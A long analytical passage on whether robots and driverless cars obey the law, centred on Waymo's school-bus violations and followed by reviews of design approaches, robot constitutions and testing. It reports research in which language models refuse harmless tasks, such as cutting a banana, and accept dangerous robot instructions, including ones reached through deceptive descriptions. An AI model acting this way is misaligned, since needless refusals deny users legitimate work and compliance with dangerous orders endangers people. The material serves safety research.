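NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October. It reasoned that Waymo's cars had very likely done the same before, because they were driving about two million miles a week. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that the city's schools had recorded six cases since May, the latest on 11 November.

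### The December 2025 recall

In December, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles and blamed a different kind of error. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer fills in, so it is the company's account and not a finding by the regulator.

Waymo's cars have features that keep them from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. These features had caused no trouble of this kind until Waymo changed how its software predicts what other road users mean to do. The new version, dated 20 August, reached most of the fleet in mid-September. From then on, a car sometimes went through the following sequence:

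1. It stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with active signals.
2. The prediction software wrongly concluded that the car was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car moved off to get out of the way, while the lights were still flashing or the stop arm was still out.

The recall report suggests that these cars recognised the bus, since they had already begun to yield to it. The software misjudged what another vehicle was trying to do, which no sensor measures directly. It then acted on that judgement because clearing the way for a priority vehicle outranked waiting for the bus.

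Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour, all between 25 September and 14 November. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes videos of 19 violations in the Austin Independent School District between 19 August and 14 November. Even if all 12 citations came from Austin, the other seven violations there would need another explanation, as would any Atlanta case from before the August release.

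Phil Koopman, a safety engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicles for about 30 years, says the company's account doesn't fit many of the videos. The recall report describes cars that stopped and then left too early, but Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many of the filmed cars did not visibly stop or even slow down. Kris Hafezizadeh, Austin's school transport director, said in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that the cars treat a school bus like a stop sign, and that some don't stop at all.

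A car that never slows down may have failed to recognise the signals, or may have recognised them too late. It may also have classified itself as being in the way before it had slowed much. A video from the bus shows only the car's movements, which are consistent with all three causes. Waymo's internal logs might show which one it was.

### Why a changed priority is not better recognition

To remedy this, Waymo changed its software so that staying out of another vehicle's way no longer takes precedence over waiting for a school bus with active signals.

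In simplified terms, the old software kept the car waiting only if it had recognised the active signals and had not concluded that the car was impeding a priority vehicle. The new software keeps the car waiting whenever it has recognised the signals.

| Situation at a bus with active signals | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Car recognises the signals and does not conclude that it is in the way | Waits | Waits |
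| Car recognises the signals but concludes that it is in the way | Moves off | Waits |
| Car does not recognise the signals | Drives on | Drives on |

The cars in the middle row had already recognised the signals, so better recognition would not have helped them. The new priority does not help a car in the bottom row, because nothing in its description of the scene triggers the duty to wait.

Waymo could have corrected the prediction software instead. That would have restored the behaviour from before August, but the next wrong prediction would have led to another offence. Changing the priority is the more reliable fix because the decision to wait no longer depends on predicting anyone's intentions. If the car still predicts wrongly, the error does no harm at a school bus, though it might elsewhere.

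The old priority was also legally wrong, whatever the facts. The Texas statute lists three events that end the duty to wait, and being in the bus's way is not among them. Koopman adds that there is no practical reason to move either, since the bus won't move until its door is closed and its signals are off. A rule reasoner that applied the statute literally would have kept the cars in the middle row where they were.

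The recall report mentions "other enhancements" to behaviour around school buses but doesn't describe them. Waymo may therefore have improved recognition as well.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo installed the new software in stages between 5 and 17 November 2025. In a letter on 5 November, it assured the Austin school district that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November with Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They counted five violations since Waymo's letter. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the Waymo and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The lawyers demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee compliance.

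Those five violations show that Waymo's assurance was premature, but they are weak evidence about the new software, because the last of them happened on 14 November, three days before every car had the update. CBS News reports a citation on 1 December, which is better evidence that the problem continued after the update.

On 24 November, NHTSA's head of defect investigations emailed Waymo to ask whether it would suspend service, as the district wanted, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service because it considered its software fixes sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars "better than human drivers in this important area" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports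 of vehicles not stopping for school buses*, 2025).

In early December, the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and ran tests for four hours. In a statement quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, the company later said it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its engineers thought recognition could be improved too, since light patterns have no bearing on which of two goals should take priority. Hafezizadeh said that two or three more violations followed the tests. On 19 December, according to Education Week, a Waymo used the opposing lane to pass a bus as a child was preparing to cross the street.

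### The wrong answer of 12 January 2026

The best-documented violation happened in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published a preliminary account in March, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

A school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street had stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way, in daylight and clear weather. Only a left-turn lane lay between the two directions of traffic. Under Texas law, this does not make them separate roadways, so the Waymo was required to stop.

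The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended.

This case belongs in the bottom row of the table. The failure arose while the car was establishing the facts, when a person gave it false information. The changed priority could not have prevented the failure, because the software was by then working from a description with no active signal to wait for.

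The question was well chosen in that it covered facts named in the law and left the legal conclusion to the software, but it combined two facts. "No" could have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the car could not tell which. With two separate questions, the car could have compared each answer with its own observations. If an agent had denied that a yellow bus with stop arms was a school bus, for instance, the software would have had good reason to ask again.

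The car could also have treated the answer as evidence instead of as the truth. Suppose agents give the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the car had put the probability of active signals at 90% before it asked. The odds of 9 to 1 shrink by a factor of 19 after a "No", which leaves

$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{9/19}{1 + 9/19} \approx 0.32.$$

If an illegal pass does 100 times as much harm as a needless wait, the car should wait whenever the probability of active signals is above about 1%. On these invented figures, a "No" would justify driving on only if the car's initial estimate of that probability was below 16%. Waiting for another look would have delayed an empty taxi by a few seconds.

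The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No", and its account does not include the images the agent saw or the car's own estimate. Five weeks before the incident, on 3 December, NHTSA had sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), telling the company to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria the car or the agent uses to decide that the car may proceed. On 14 January, two days after the incident on East Oltorf Street, the district reported another Waymo passing a bus, this time on a special-needs route.

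### How human drivers behave at school buses

Six vehicles passed the bus on East Oltorf Street. Before the agent replied, three passenger cars passed in the lane next to the bus and another passed in the oncoming direction. The agent then gave the Waymo the wrong answer, and it passed too, followed by the car behind it. Until then, the Waymo had obeyed the law better than the first four drivers.

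Education Week cites a survey-based estimate of 42 million such violations a year in the United States. In Austin, where the district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, drivers now commit a little over 7,000 a year, down from between 10,000 and 12,000. Waymo's 24 violations by mid-January were a tiny share of the total.

Waymos also make up a tiny share of Austin's cars. School Transportation News calculated that one in 263 ordinary vehicles had illegally passed a bus, compared with one in four Waymos, a rate about 65 times as high. Koopman put the human rate at roughly 1% and assumed a larger Waymo fleet of 200 cars. The same 24 violations then come to 12 per 100 Waymos, about 12 times the human rate.

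Neither comparison accounts for how often each car meets a stopped bus. A taxi is on the road for much of the day, while most private cars are parked. If a Waymo met ten times as many stopped buses as a private car, School Transportation News's ratio would fall from 65 to 6.5 and Koopman's from 12 to 1.2. The fair measure is violations per encounter. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus, but the public has not seen the answer. The figure is even harder to get for human drivers, because stop-arm cameras are meant to photograph vehicles that fail to stop.

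Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, compares repeat tickets instead. About 98% of drivers who received a ticket in the autumn term did not get a second one, whereas Waymo's cars kept getting them. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026). This is a fair criticism if the whole fleet counts as one driver, which makes sense for cars that run the same software. The repeat rate might look much better if each car were counted separately, but it would mean little, because a ticket for one Waymo changes nothing in that car until engineers improve the software in all of them at once.

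Waymo cites its safety record, which by its own figures includes twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. None of the incidents it linked to the recall involved a collision, and it says the systems that detect pedestrians kept working throughout. But a car can break the law without hitting anyone. Speaking about the Austin incidents, Waymo product manager Vishay Nihalani conceded to Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough". Koopman wants a stricter comparison, in which a driverless taxi must be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each situation, so that good driving elsewhere can't make up for passing a stopped school bus.

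### The federal recall query of November 2026

By early March 2026, the district had issued Waymo 25 tickets since August, but the pace had slowed. Nineteen violations came in the first three months of the school year, about 1.5 a week by the district's count. Five more came in roughly the eight weeks after the fix, and one in the eight weeks after that. The winter holidays account for some of the drop, but probably not most of it.

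On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. The agency says most of the incidents reported during its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, by which date Waymo had finished updating its cars. It is also examining what caused those later incidents.

Local records contain at least 25 incidents from before that date, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. If NHTSA counted all of them, there must have been at least 26 afterwards to make a majority, and Austin's tickets account for only six of those. The rest would have happened elsewhere or gone unticketed. But NHTSA may have counted differently. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, notes that the total is confidential and that the filing lists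 only eight citations from Austin. NHTSA also asked Waymo about less clear cases, such as passing a bus whose stop arm was just starting to extend.

The incidents after the fix show that the recall did not end the problem, and at least one of them, on 12 January, had a cause that the recall did not address. Although most of the incidents came after the fix, this does not prove that the fix failed. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, and almost a year has passed since then, so the later incidents could outnumber the earlier ones even if each encounter with a stopped bus had become safer.

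Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has "received no citations since March 2026", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Nobody outside the company appears to have confirmed this, but it is consistent with the slowdown in Austin. A lack of citations is good evidence in that city, where every bus has a camera, although the eight months include the summer holidays. It is weaker evidence in places where a car gets a ticket only if an officer is watching. The first incident that Waymo traced to the faulty software led to no citation, and the company found it through its own monitoring.

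Both federal inquiries remain open. Texas has adopted rules that require companies to certify in writing that their vehicles can obey traffic law. The rules are due to take effect at the end of May 2026, and the Texas Tribune's account of them mentions no maximum rate of violations.

### A simple rule and a single company

No known explanation for these incidents involves doubt about what the law means. The rule is short, every driver learns it, and a bus signals with bright colours and flashing lights. A perfect encoding of the statute would have prevented the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the wrong priority, but not the incident on East Oltorf Street, where the car received a false answer. Even a simple rule can depend on facts that a car has to observe from a poor angle, predict, or get from a person in another state.

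Waymo's record is too narrow to establish how common such failures are among driverless cars, because it comes from one company and mostly from one generation of its software. Austin looks bad partly because its cameras film every bus, and a company operating in a city without them could be doing worse without anyone knowing. The record is also not enough to determine whether a car with an explicit rule reasoner would do better than one that has learned to drive from examples. Koopman suspects that Waymo's trouble began with a move to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system turns sensor data into driving, but he calls this speculation. Waymo has disclosed only that it changed its method of prediction.

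## Designs that reduce the need to judge each action

The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road while school buses were running. This would have prevented most of the violations without any improvement in the cars' perception, because they would seldom have met a stopped bus. Engineers, cities and lawmakers have several other ways to reduce the legal judgements a robot must make, but all of them still require someone to establish the facts.

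### Guaranteeing, reasoning and training

Prakken compares three approaches to building a car that obeys the law. In *regimentation*, the designers make sure beforehand that the machine cannot behave unlawfully, and the machine never reasons about law. Engineers have always treated ordinary machines this way. For software, they can use *model checking*, in which a program searches a mathematical model of the machine for any behaviour that breaks a rule.

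Regimentation lets designers do much of the inference before the robot is in use. Prakken gives the example of a car with a fixed policy of choosing the fastest lane in a motorway traffic jam. Its designers can work out in advance that Dutch law allows this unless an official orders the car to keep right. But the car still has to recognise that it is on a motorway, that the traffic is jammed, and that no official is giving orders. A model checker can't prove that these conditions hold, since its result applies only if the model matches the actual road.

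This approach suits closed surroundings with few legal conditions, such as a warehouse where a fence keeps people out. On public roads, designers can't predict everything a car will meet. Car makers often test against "play books" of scenarios, but Prakken cites a warning from the researchers Leenes and Lucivero that the understanding of the law behind these scenarios may be incomplete or too simple. That understanding is hard to check because it isn't written down in the play books.

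A car can also *reason* about the law while driving, using a rule reasoner of the kind described so far. It then has to do all the perception and inference on the road, in the statute's terms. An engineer can add or replace a rule without retraining the car, so the approach makes sense where laws differ between places. It also makes sense where somebody will later want to know why the car acted as it did. But as Prakken notes, a rule reasoner can't recognise that a situation calls for an exception that nobody has programmed.

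In the *training* approach, the car learns lawful behaviour from examples, and engineers test the result. Whoever selects or scores the examples must know which of them were lawful, so perception errors can enter before the car drives. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with a reward for obeying encoded traffic rules and a penalty for departing from an expert's actions. A separate vision-language model extracted the facts of each scene, and the training software used them to check whether a proposed action would break a rule. On held-out data from a driving simulator, the trained model predicted the expert's actions better and obeyed more of the encoded rules than a model that had only imitated the expert. But if the vision-language model overlooked a stop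 arm during training, the car would learn from the reward to drive past it, and a test that relied on facts from the same vision-language model would not reveal the mistake.

Training is the natural choice for skills that are hard to describe but easy to find examples of, such as merging into dense traffic. It is a poor choice for rare conditions, such as a highway patrol's traffic break. Prakken suspects that training robots for daily life might require solving the whole problem of common sense.

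He argues that all three approaches require a formal statement of the law. Engineers can't check each behaviour against a single rule, because whether a manoeuvre is lawful depends on how several rules rank against one another.

### Whether the problem belongs to rule-based agents

Some would say that a robot that weighed outcomes or learned from examples would cope better with imperfect facts than one that followed explicit rules. An agent that combines learning with rules is a good test of this claim.

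Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, describe an agent that learns by trial and error to deliver a package across a narrow bridge. People wander about and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless someone pulls them out. If the agent walks into a person on the bridge, it pushes them in. The example has two morally relevant facts, $B$ ("a person is on the bridge") and $D$ ("a person is drowning"), and two ranked rules:

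$$\delta_1:\ B \to \text{wait}, \qquad \delta_2:\ D \to \text{rescue}, \qquad \delta_1 < \delta_2.$$

Before each step, a filter called a *shield* removes the actions that conflict with the agent's obligations. If only $B$ holds, the agent must wait. If both facts hold and it can wait and rescue at once, it must do both. If the person on the bridge blocks the way to the drowning person, $\delta_2$ defeats $\delta_1$ and the agent goes to the rescue. The agent learns these rules from a "moral judge", which may be a person or a program. After a mistake, the judge tells the agent what it should have done and for what reason, and the agent revises its rules.

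The agent does not have to perceive anything morally relevant, because each state of the simulated world comes with $B$ and $D$ as labels. It also receives a list of the first steps that count as waiting or rescuing in each state. Briggs's M1 failed because it lacked such a list. Baum and colleagues leave two tasks to later work: having the agent learn these connections and evaluating the design.

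Now suppose a real robot has to work out the labels itself. It detects a dark shape in the water that could be a person or a log, and somebody is standing on the bridge in its way. If the robot treats any fact with a probability above 50% as true, it waits when the shape is 49% likely to be a person and goes when it is 51% likely, so a tiny change in perception reverses its decision.

An agent that weighs outcomes also has a point at which it changes its mind. Let $r$ be the chance that a rescue succeeds and $d$ the chance that the person it pushes off the bridge drowns. If it counts every life equally, it goes when

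$$p\,r > d.$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $d = 0.2$, it goes when $p$ is above 22%. Near that point the two actions are almost equally good, so a small error in estimating $p$ does little harm. The rule-based robot can do much worse, because it waits when $p$ is 49%, although going would save $0.49 \times 0.9 - 0.2 \approx 0.24$ lives on average.

The critics of rules are right about this loss, but the 50% threshold causes it. If the designers lower the threshold to 22%, both robots act alike. The designers must estimate $r$ and $d$ to choose that threshold, and the outcome-weighing robot must estimate them afresh each time. If the water is so cold that $r$ is only 0.3, the right threshold is 67%, and a robot that doesn't notice the cold will choose wrongly. Weighing outcomes requires the robot to know more than following the rule does, and it works better than a well-chosen threshold only if the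 robot's estimates on the spot are better than the designers' estimates in advance. A robot trained on examples must also respond differently to a person and a log.

The critics' case is stronger when nobody has named the relevant condition. Suppose a man on the shore has a heart attack. The rule-based robot has no label for this, so it delivers its package. The judge can't correct it either, because a rule's condition must come from the fixed set of labels. An outcome-weighing robot that counts only drownings would also walk past him. A system trained on a wide range of material might recognise the emergency even though no programmer had listed it.

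This gap matters less for legal duties than for moral ones because most of the conditions for a legal duty are written in the statute. Among legal duties, it matters most for catch-all provisions such as the Dutch ban on causing danger on the road.

### Changing the surroundings or the law

A robot's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. A narrow domain removes whole groups of legal conditions that the robot would otherwise have to judge. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, suggest that if nobody can show that a general-purpose robot is safe, engineers might instead validate it for particular domains.

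Restricting a robot's operating domain reduces the service it can provide. The hours that the Austin district named total 8 hours and 10 minutes, about a third of the day, and include both rush hours. The robot must also detect when it is leaving its domain. A clock or a map boundary is enough for some limits, but a limit such as "dry roads only" requires perception. Unexpected situations can still arise within the permitted area. Waymo had already reduced its cars' exposure to freeway closures when three cars entered closed lanes on one day.

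Authorities could also publish traffic rules in a form that programs can read. Manas and colleagues report that in 2021 the US Federal Highway Administration began developing a prototype database of traffic regulations for automated vehicles, and that the researchers Shi and Wang have used digitised rules to guide a car's route through traffic. Each developer now has to encode the law for itself, which Jian and colleagues call labour-intensive and costly to maintain. A public database would move that work to the government and avoid much duplication, but one wrong entry could cause errors in every manufacturer's cars at once. Prakken sees a benefit for lawmakers, who could test a formal version of their rules for conflicts that no priority rule resolves.

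Temporary orders are harder to publish than statutes. California's system for notifying driverless cars of closed zones depends on someone reporting each closure in time, so a car can't infer from the absence of a message that a road is open. The authority also has to authenticate its messages, or someone could close a street to these cars by sending a fake one.

Electronic tags could greatly reduce how much a household robot has to guess about who owns what. Hashimoto and colleagues' robot asked nearly as many questions as there were objects, so tagging the objects would take a family about as much effort as answering them, and the robot would not need to infer ownership from who had used what. But the family would have to rewrite a tag after every gift or sale. A robot that treated untagged things as ownerless might throw away a visitor's scarf, while one that treated them all as somebody's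 property couldn't empty the bin. Tags are also easy to move, so Briggs's dishonest operator could put his own tag on the red tower.

Permissions need similar records. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots at work, points out that tests of a robot's AI model don't settle what a specific robot may do at a specific site, so it adds further layers of governance. For example, a hospital could give each robot a signed list of the rooms it may enter and the people who may command it. Staff would have to update the list whenever someone changed jobs, and a missed update would either block legitimate work or let a former employee keep commanding the robot.

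Lawmakers could also replace vague rules with precise ones. Prakken thinks this is more promising than having cars reason about past court cases, which in the Netherlands are too few and too inconsistent to yield useful advice on driving. A manufacturer needs only a policy that complies with a vague term, not the term's full meaning. Government, industry and perhaps insurers could agree on such policies, for instance by defining the "short distance" at which a driver must dip the headlights as 100 metres.

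Any such number will be too strict in some places and too lax in others, and a fixed rule can't cover dangers its drafters did not foresee. If the new standards applied only to machines, people and robots would share the road under different rules. Precision also helps only with interpretation, and Waymo vehicles broke Texas's school bus law even though it was already precise.

### Language models that read the law

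In 2009, according to a paper from Google DeepMind, roboticists said they could not build Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics into a machine because the laws were in English. Language models have removed that obstacle. Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Driving with Regulation*, use them to advise a car in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, describes the scene from the car's cameras, including the road, other road users, signs, lights and lane markings.
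2. It condenses the description into a search query. A retrieval program compares the query with state law, city regulations, the state driver's manual, court cases and driving customs, and returns the most similar sentences.
3. A language model sorts these into mandatory rules and safety advice, and checks each possible manoeuvre against both.
4. The system selects a manoeuvre that is lawful and safe.

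Cai and colleagues first tested the system on 30 situations described in text, with 76 manoeuvres to judge. The system judged all 76 correctly with the retrieved rules, while the model without them got 82% right. The model wrongly classed passing a stopped school bus on a divided road as illegal, though Massachusetts allows it, and driving on the shoulder without an emergency as legal, though a Massachusetts court had treated it as a violation.

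The perfect score on this test is limited evidence of the system's ability, because the researchers drew the situations from Boston's traffic rules and the state driver's manual, which were also among the system's sources. The text also stated the legal conditions, so a model that read "divided road" did not have to distinguish a concrete barrier from a turn lane. On real camera scenes from Boston and Singapore, the system chose correctly in 32 of 35, or 91%. We would expect a drop when the system has to perceive the conditions itself, but the scenes were different and the sample is small, so we can't attribute the whole drop to perception.

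The system adapts easily to a new place. When the researchers replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, it correctly classified a right turn on red as illegal there. But the results of Jian and colleagues suggest that retrieval will sometimes miss a rule.

The system's speed is another limitation, as retrieval and reasoning took 0.67 seconds on average, or 2 seconds with a full explanation. A car at 30 mph travels 9 metres in 0.67 seconds and 27 metres in 2 seconds. Cai and colleagues consider about one update a second enough for choosing manoeuvres, and the system is that fast only without the full explanation. They leave braking and steering to faster software. In their road test on a university campus, a person drove while the system ran in the background.

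### Robot constitutions

A robot *constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that engineers place at the start of a model's instructions. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write such rules. One model proposed a dangerous addition to a photograph of an ordinary room, such as a chainsaw on the table, and another edited the picture to include it. The first model then wrote instructions that would be harmless or harmful in that scene, and a rule against the harmful ones. To improve a rule, a model invented a case where following it would go wrong, then amended the rule to cover that case.

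The Google DeepMind team compared constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation. "Alignment" is the share of answers that agreed with people's. To see how much guidance came from the rules themselves, the researchers told the model in half of the tests to treat good as bad and bad as good but still obey its constitution. The table gives some results for one model, Gemini 1.5 Pro.

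| Rules given to the model | Characters | Alignment, normal | Alignment, values reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| A short appeal to what a good person would do, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules drawn from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

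In normal use, the constitution with the best average added only about four points, and a far shorter text did slightly better. The comparison also favours the constitutions, because the model without one answered a vaguer question. Long lists of rules were most useful when the model's own values had been reversed. Sermanet and colleagues explain that a specific rule, such as one against leaving a fenced area, needs little interpretation, whereas "act as a good person would" depends entirely on the model's idea of good. But a text of 300,000 characters is hard for people to review and slow for a robot to process before each action.

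In a live video demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand because one of its rules prohibited harming living things. It also refused to let somebody cut a banana, because another rule protected fragile items, and objected to cutting an egg, which it treated as a living thing. People might disagree about the egg, but refusing the banana was a failure of common sense. Writing rules in English spares programmers the work of encoding them, but it brings back open texture, because the model must judge what counts as "fragile" or "living".

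A constitution also depends on true input. Sermanet and colleagues point out that if a robot knows its surroundings only from text, someone can tell it that the bomb on its back is a cake, and no rule will prevent the harm. They propose a separate "safety brain" that receives trustworthy camera images and checks every command against the constitution. In a small test on seven driving commands from an earlier study of attacks on robots, a second check of this kind caught every harmful command. It did so with some constitutions and, after extra prompting, without any constitution.

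The ASIMOV benchmark measures what people find undesirable, not what is illegal. A robot could score perfectly on it without knowing that parking in a loading bay is forbidden, because parking there harms nobody in the picture.

### Common sense in text and in pictures

In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested what language models know about physical danger by turning hospital injury reports into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 named the most likely injury in an average of 92.3% of the scenarios.

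The models did worse when they had to find the danger in a video rather than in text. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower, though the drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro was modest. The videos were AI-generated, which may have made some of them hard to interpret, but human raters had agreed on the answers.

Another part of the benchmark resembles a legal check more closely. The researchers told each model a rule about its robot's body, for example that it may lift up to 10 kg with one arm and must use both arms for anything heavier, up to 20 kg. They then showed it a picture and asked it to point to the objects it could handle within the rule. Depending on the model, between 38.6% and 75% of responses broke the rule, even though it was stated explicitly. To apply it, the model had to judge each object's weight from its appearance, which the rule could not help with.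 A model further trained on worked examples did better than all the general-purpose ones.

These models date from 2025, and their successors have improved. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports significant gains in following safety instructions and on a test of safety near people. Google DeepMind (2026) has also added a benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests how a robot's model coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty.

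### Unlawful and dangerous orders

A robot that understands the law can still fail to recognise a crime when someone describes it as a series of movements. In December 2023, Azeem and colleagues gave four chatbots 31 harmful tasks and some harmless ones, and asked whether each was acceptable for a robot. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one of the harmful tasks, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 eight, and HuggingChat with Llama 2 ten.

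ChatGPT and HuggingChat rejected "sexual predation" but accepted photographing a shower room every 15 minutes. They repeated M1's mistake by recognizing the offence when it was named but not inferring that the act was an instance of it. All four models accepted taking away people's mobility aids without permission. Moving a wheelchair into a corner may be ordinary tidying if its user has agreed, so the verdict depended on consent, which the models did not check.

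The researchers ran each test once, on chatbots that are now very old, without any robot moving. They treat a system as unsafe if it fails even once, as aircraft engineers would with a critical part. That standard is sensible for deciding whether to release a robot, but it can't be used to estimate how often one would do harm.

Newer models have controlled real robot arms in similar tests. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave six of them four dangerous instructions, 20 times each. Four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, mostly refused to stab a baby doll. The other three instructions were to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver into a toaster, and a lithium power bank into a pot of water, and no model refused any of them more than once in 20 attempts. Two of these instructions concealed part of the danger by calling the objects only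 "the can" and "the black brick", so a model had to recognise the object and infer what would happen to it.

Failure to recognize danger may only partly explain why models carry out dangerous instructions. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) compares how seven models respond to such instructions in text, in simulation and on a real robot, and finds that their refusals do not carry over to robot control. A model can evidently recognize that an act is dangerous and still carry it out when controlling a robot.

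Models also seldom notice that they lack a fact. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) collected 6,069 robot instructions that were ambiguous, impossible, based on a false premise, or otherwise unresolvable from what the robot could perceive. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0% of them, and Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model made for robots, held back on 16.5%. A robot that behaved this way would take a parcel from the wrong doorstep rather than ask whose it was.

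One remedy is to have a second model review each action against a written policy. *LEASH* (2026) tests this design. When a weaker model, GPT-6 Luna, planned the actions, between 25 and 33 unsafe ones still passed the check. Gemini 4 Argon understood spatial layouts well but sometimes ignored the policy, and 13 of its unsafe actions passed. *STAGE* (2026) describes a check on whether a robot's actions match the meaning of its instructions, but warns that a robot can pass this check and still act unsafely because of perception errors.

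Given these results, it is safer to let a language model restrict a robot's actions than to let it authorize them. If the model can only veto an action or ask a question, its mistakes cause needless stops, but the robot's other checks still apply. If it can also approve actions that those checks would have blocked, a single misread picture can lead the robot to break the law.

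## Testing whether the robot obeys the law

A count of violations doesn't show engineers what to repair, because a car that drives past a stopped school bus may have missed the lights, applied the wrong rule or braked too late. Engineers can separate these causes by running the same scenes three times and letting the robot handle more of the task itself each time.

### Running the same scenes three times

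1. **Labelled facts.** People write down the facts of each scene, such as "the bus's signal is on". The rule reasoner uses these labels to decide whether a proposed action is lawful. If the labels are right, a wrong verdict must come from the reasoner or from a badly encoded rule.
2. **Perceived facts.** The robot's own software works out the facts from the sensor data, and the same reasoner judges the same actions.
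3. **The whole robot.** The robot acts, in a simulator or on a test track, and the testers judge what it did.

Suppose the reasoner reaches the right verdict in 99% of 1,000 scenes when given labelled facts and in 93% when given perceived facts. Only the facts differed between the two runs, so perception and inference account for the six-point drop. A better reasoner could gain about one point, so the engineers should work on making the robot's facts more accurate.

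Six points is a net figure, because a wrong fact sometimes cancels out a wrong rule. If this happened in 5 of the 10 scenes that the reasoner misjudged from labelled facts, then wrong facts must have caused new errors in 65 scenes, not 60. The engineers have to compare the runs scene by scene to find the actual number.

Testers can also restore only some of the labels. Suppose they correct only the facts that sensors should detect, such as flashing lights, and the score rises from 93% to 97%. Perception errors then account for four of the six lost points. Errors about facts the robot had to infer, such as whether the person directing traffic is an official, account for the other two.

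Running the whole robot can reveal faults that checking its verdicts alone would miss. A car may reach the right verdict and still break the law because its planner ranks another goal higher, as Waymo's did at school buses. But a car may also act lawfully by luck, for instance by stopping behind another car at a red light it overlooked. Recordings aren't enough for testing the whole robot, because once it brakes earlier than the recorded car did, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the robot would encounter.

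A car that learned to drive from examples may have no separate reasoner to test. Testers can still give it pairs of scenes that differ in one legal fact, such as a concrete barrier in place of a turn lane, and check whether its behaviour changes.

### When lawyers disagree about the right answer

To score any of these runs, the testers need an agreed verdict for each scene. Suppose two lawyers independently mark each action as lawful or unlawful, and they agree on 95% of the scenes. If each makes mistakes at the same rate $e$, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

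$$2e(1-e) = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad e \approx 2.6\%.$$

A perfect reasoner would score only 97.4% against either lawyer's answers. A reasoner that scores 99% against one lawyer has probably copied some of that lawyer's mistakes.

The comparison between runs suffers much less. If the lawyer's mistakes are independent of the robot's, a true accuracy of $a$ shows up as

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a.$$

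A true difference of six points therefore appears as 5.7 points. Testers can locate a fault fairly well with imperfect labels, but they can't use them to certify that a robot is right 99% of the time.

A majority vote of three such lawyers would be wrong in about 0.2% of scenes. But adding lawyers doesn't help where the law has open texture, because there is no settled answer for the majority to find. It would be sensible to report such scenes, like the borderline manoeuvres in the Queensland overtaking study, separately instead of forcing a verdict.

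The factual labels can be wrong too. People who watch only the robot's recording can't label a lamp that its cameras didn't capture, so they need another source, such as a camera on the bus.

### What to count

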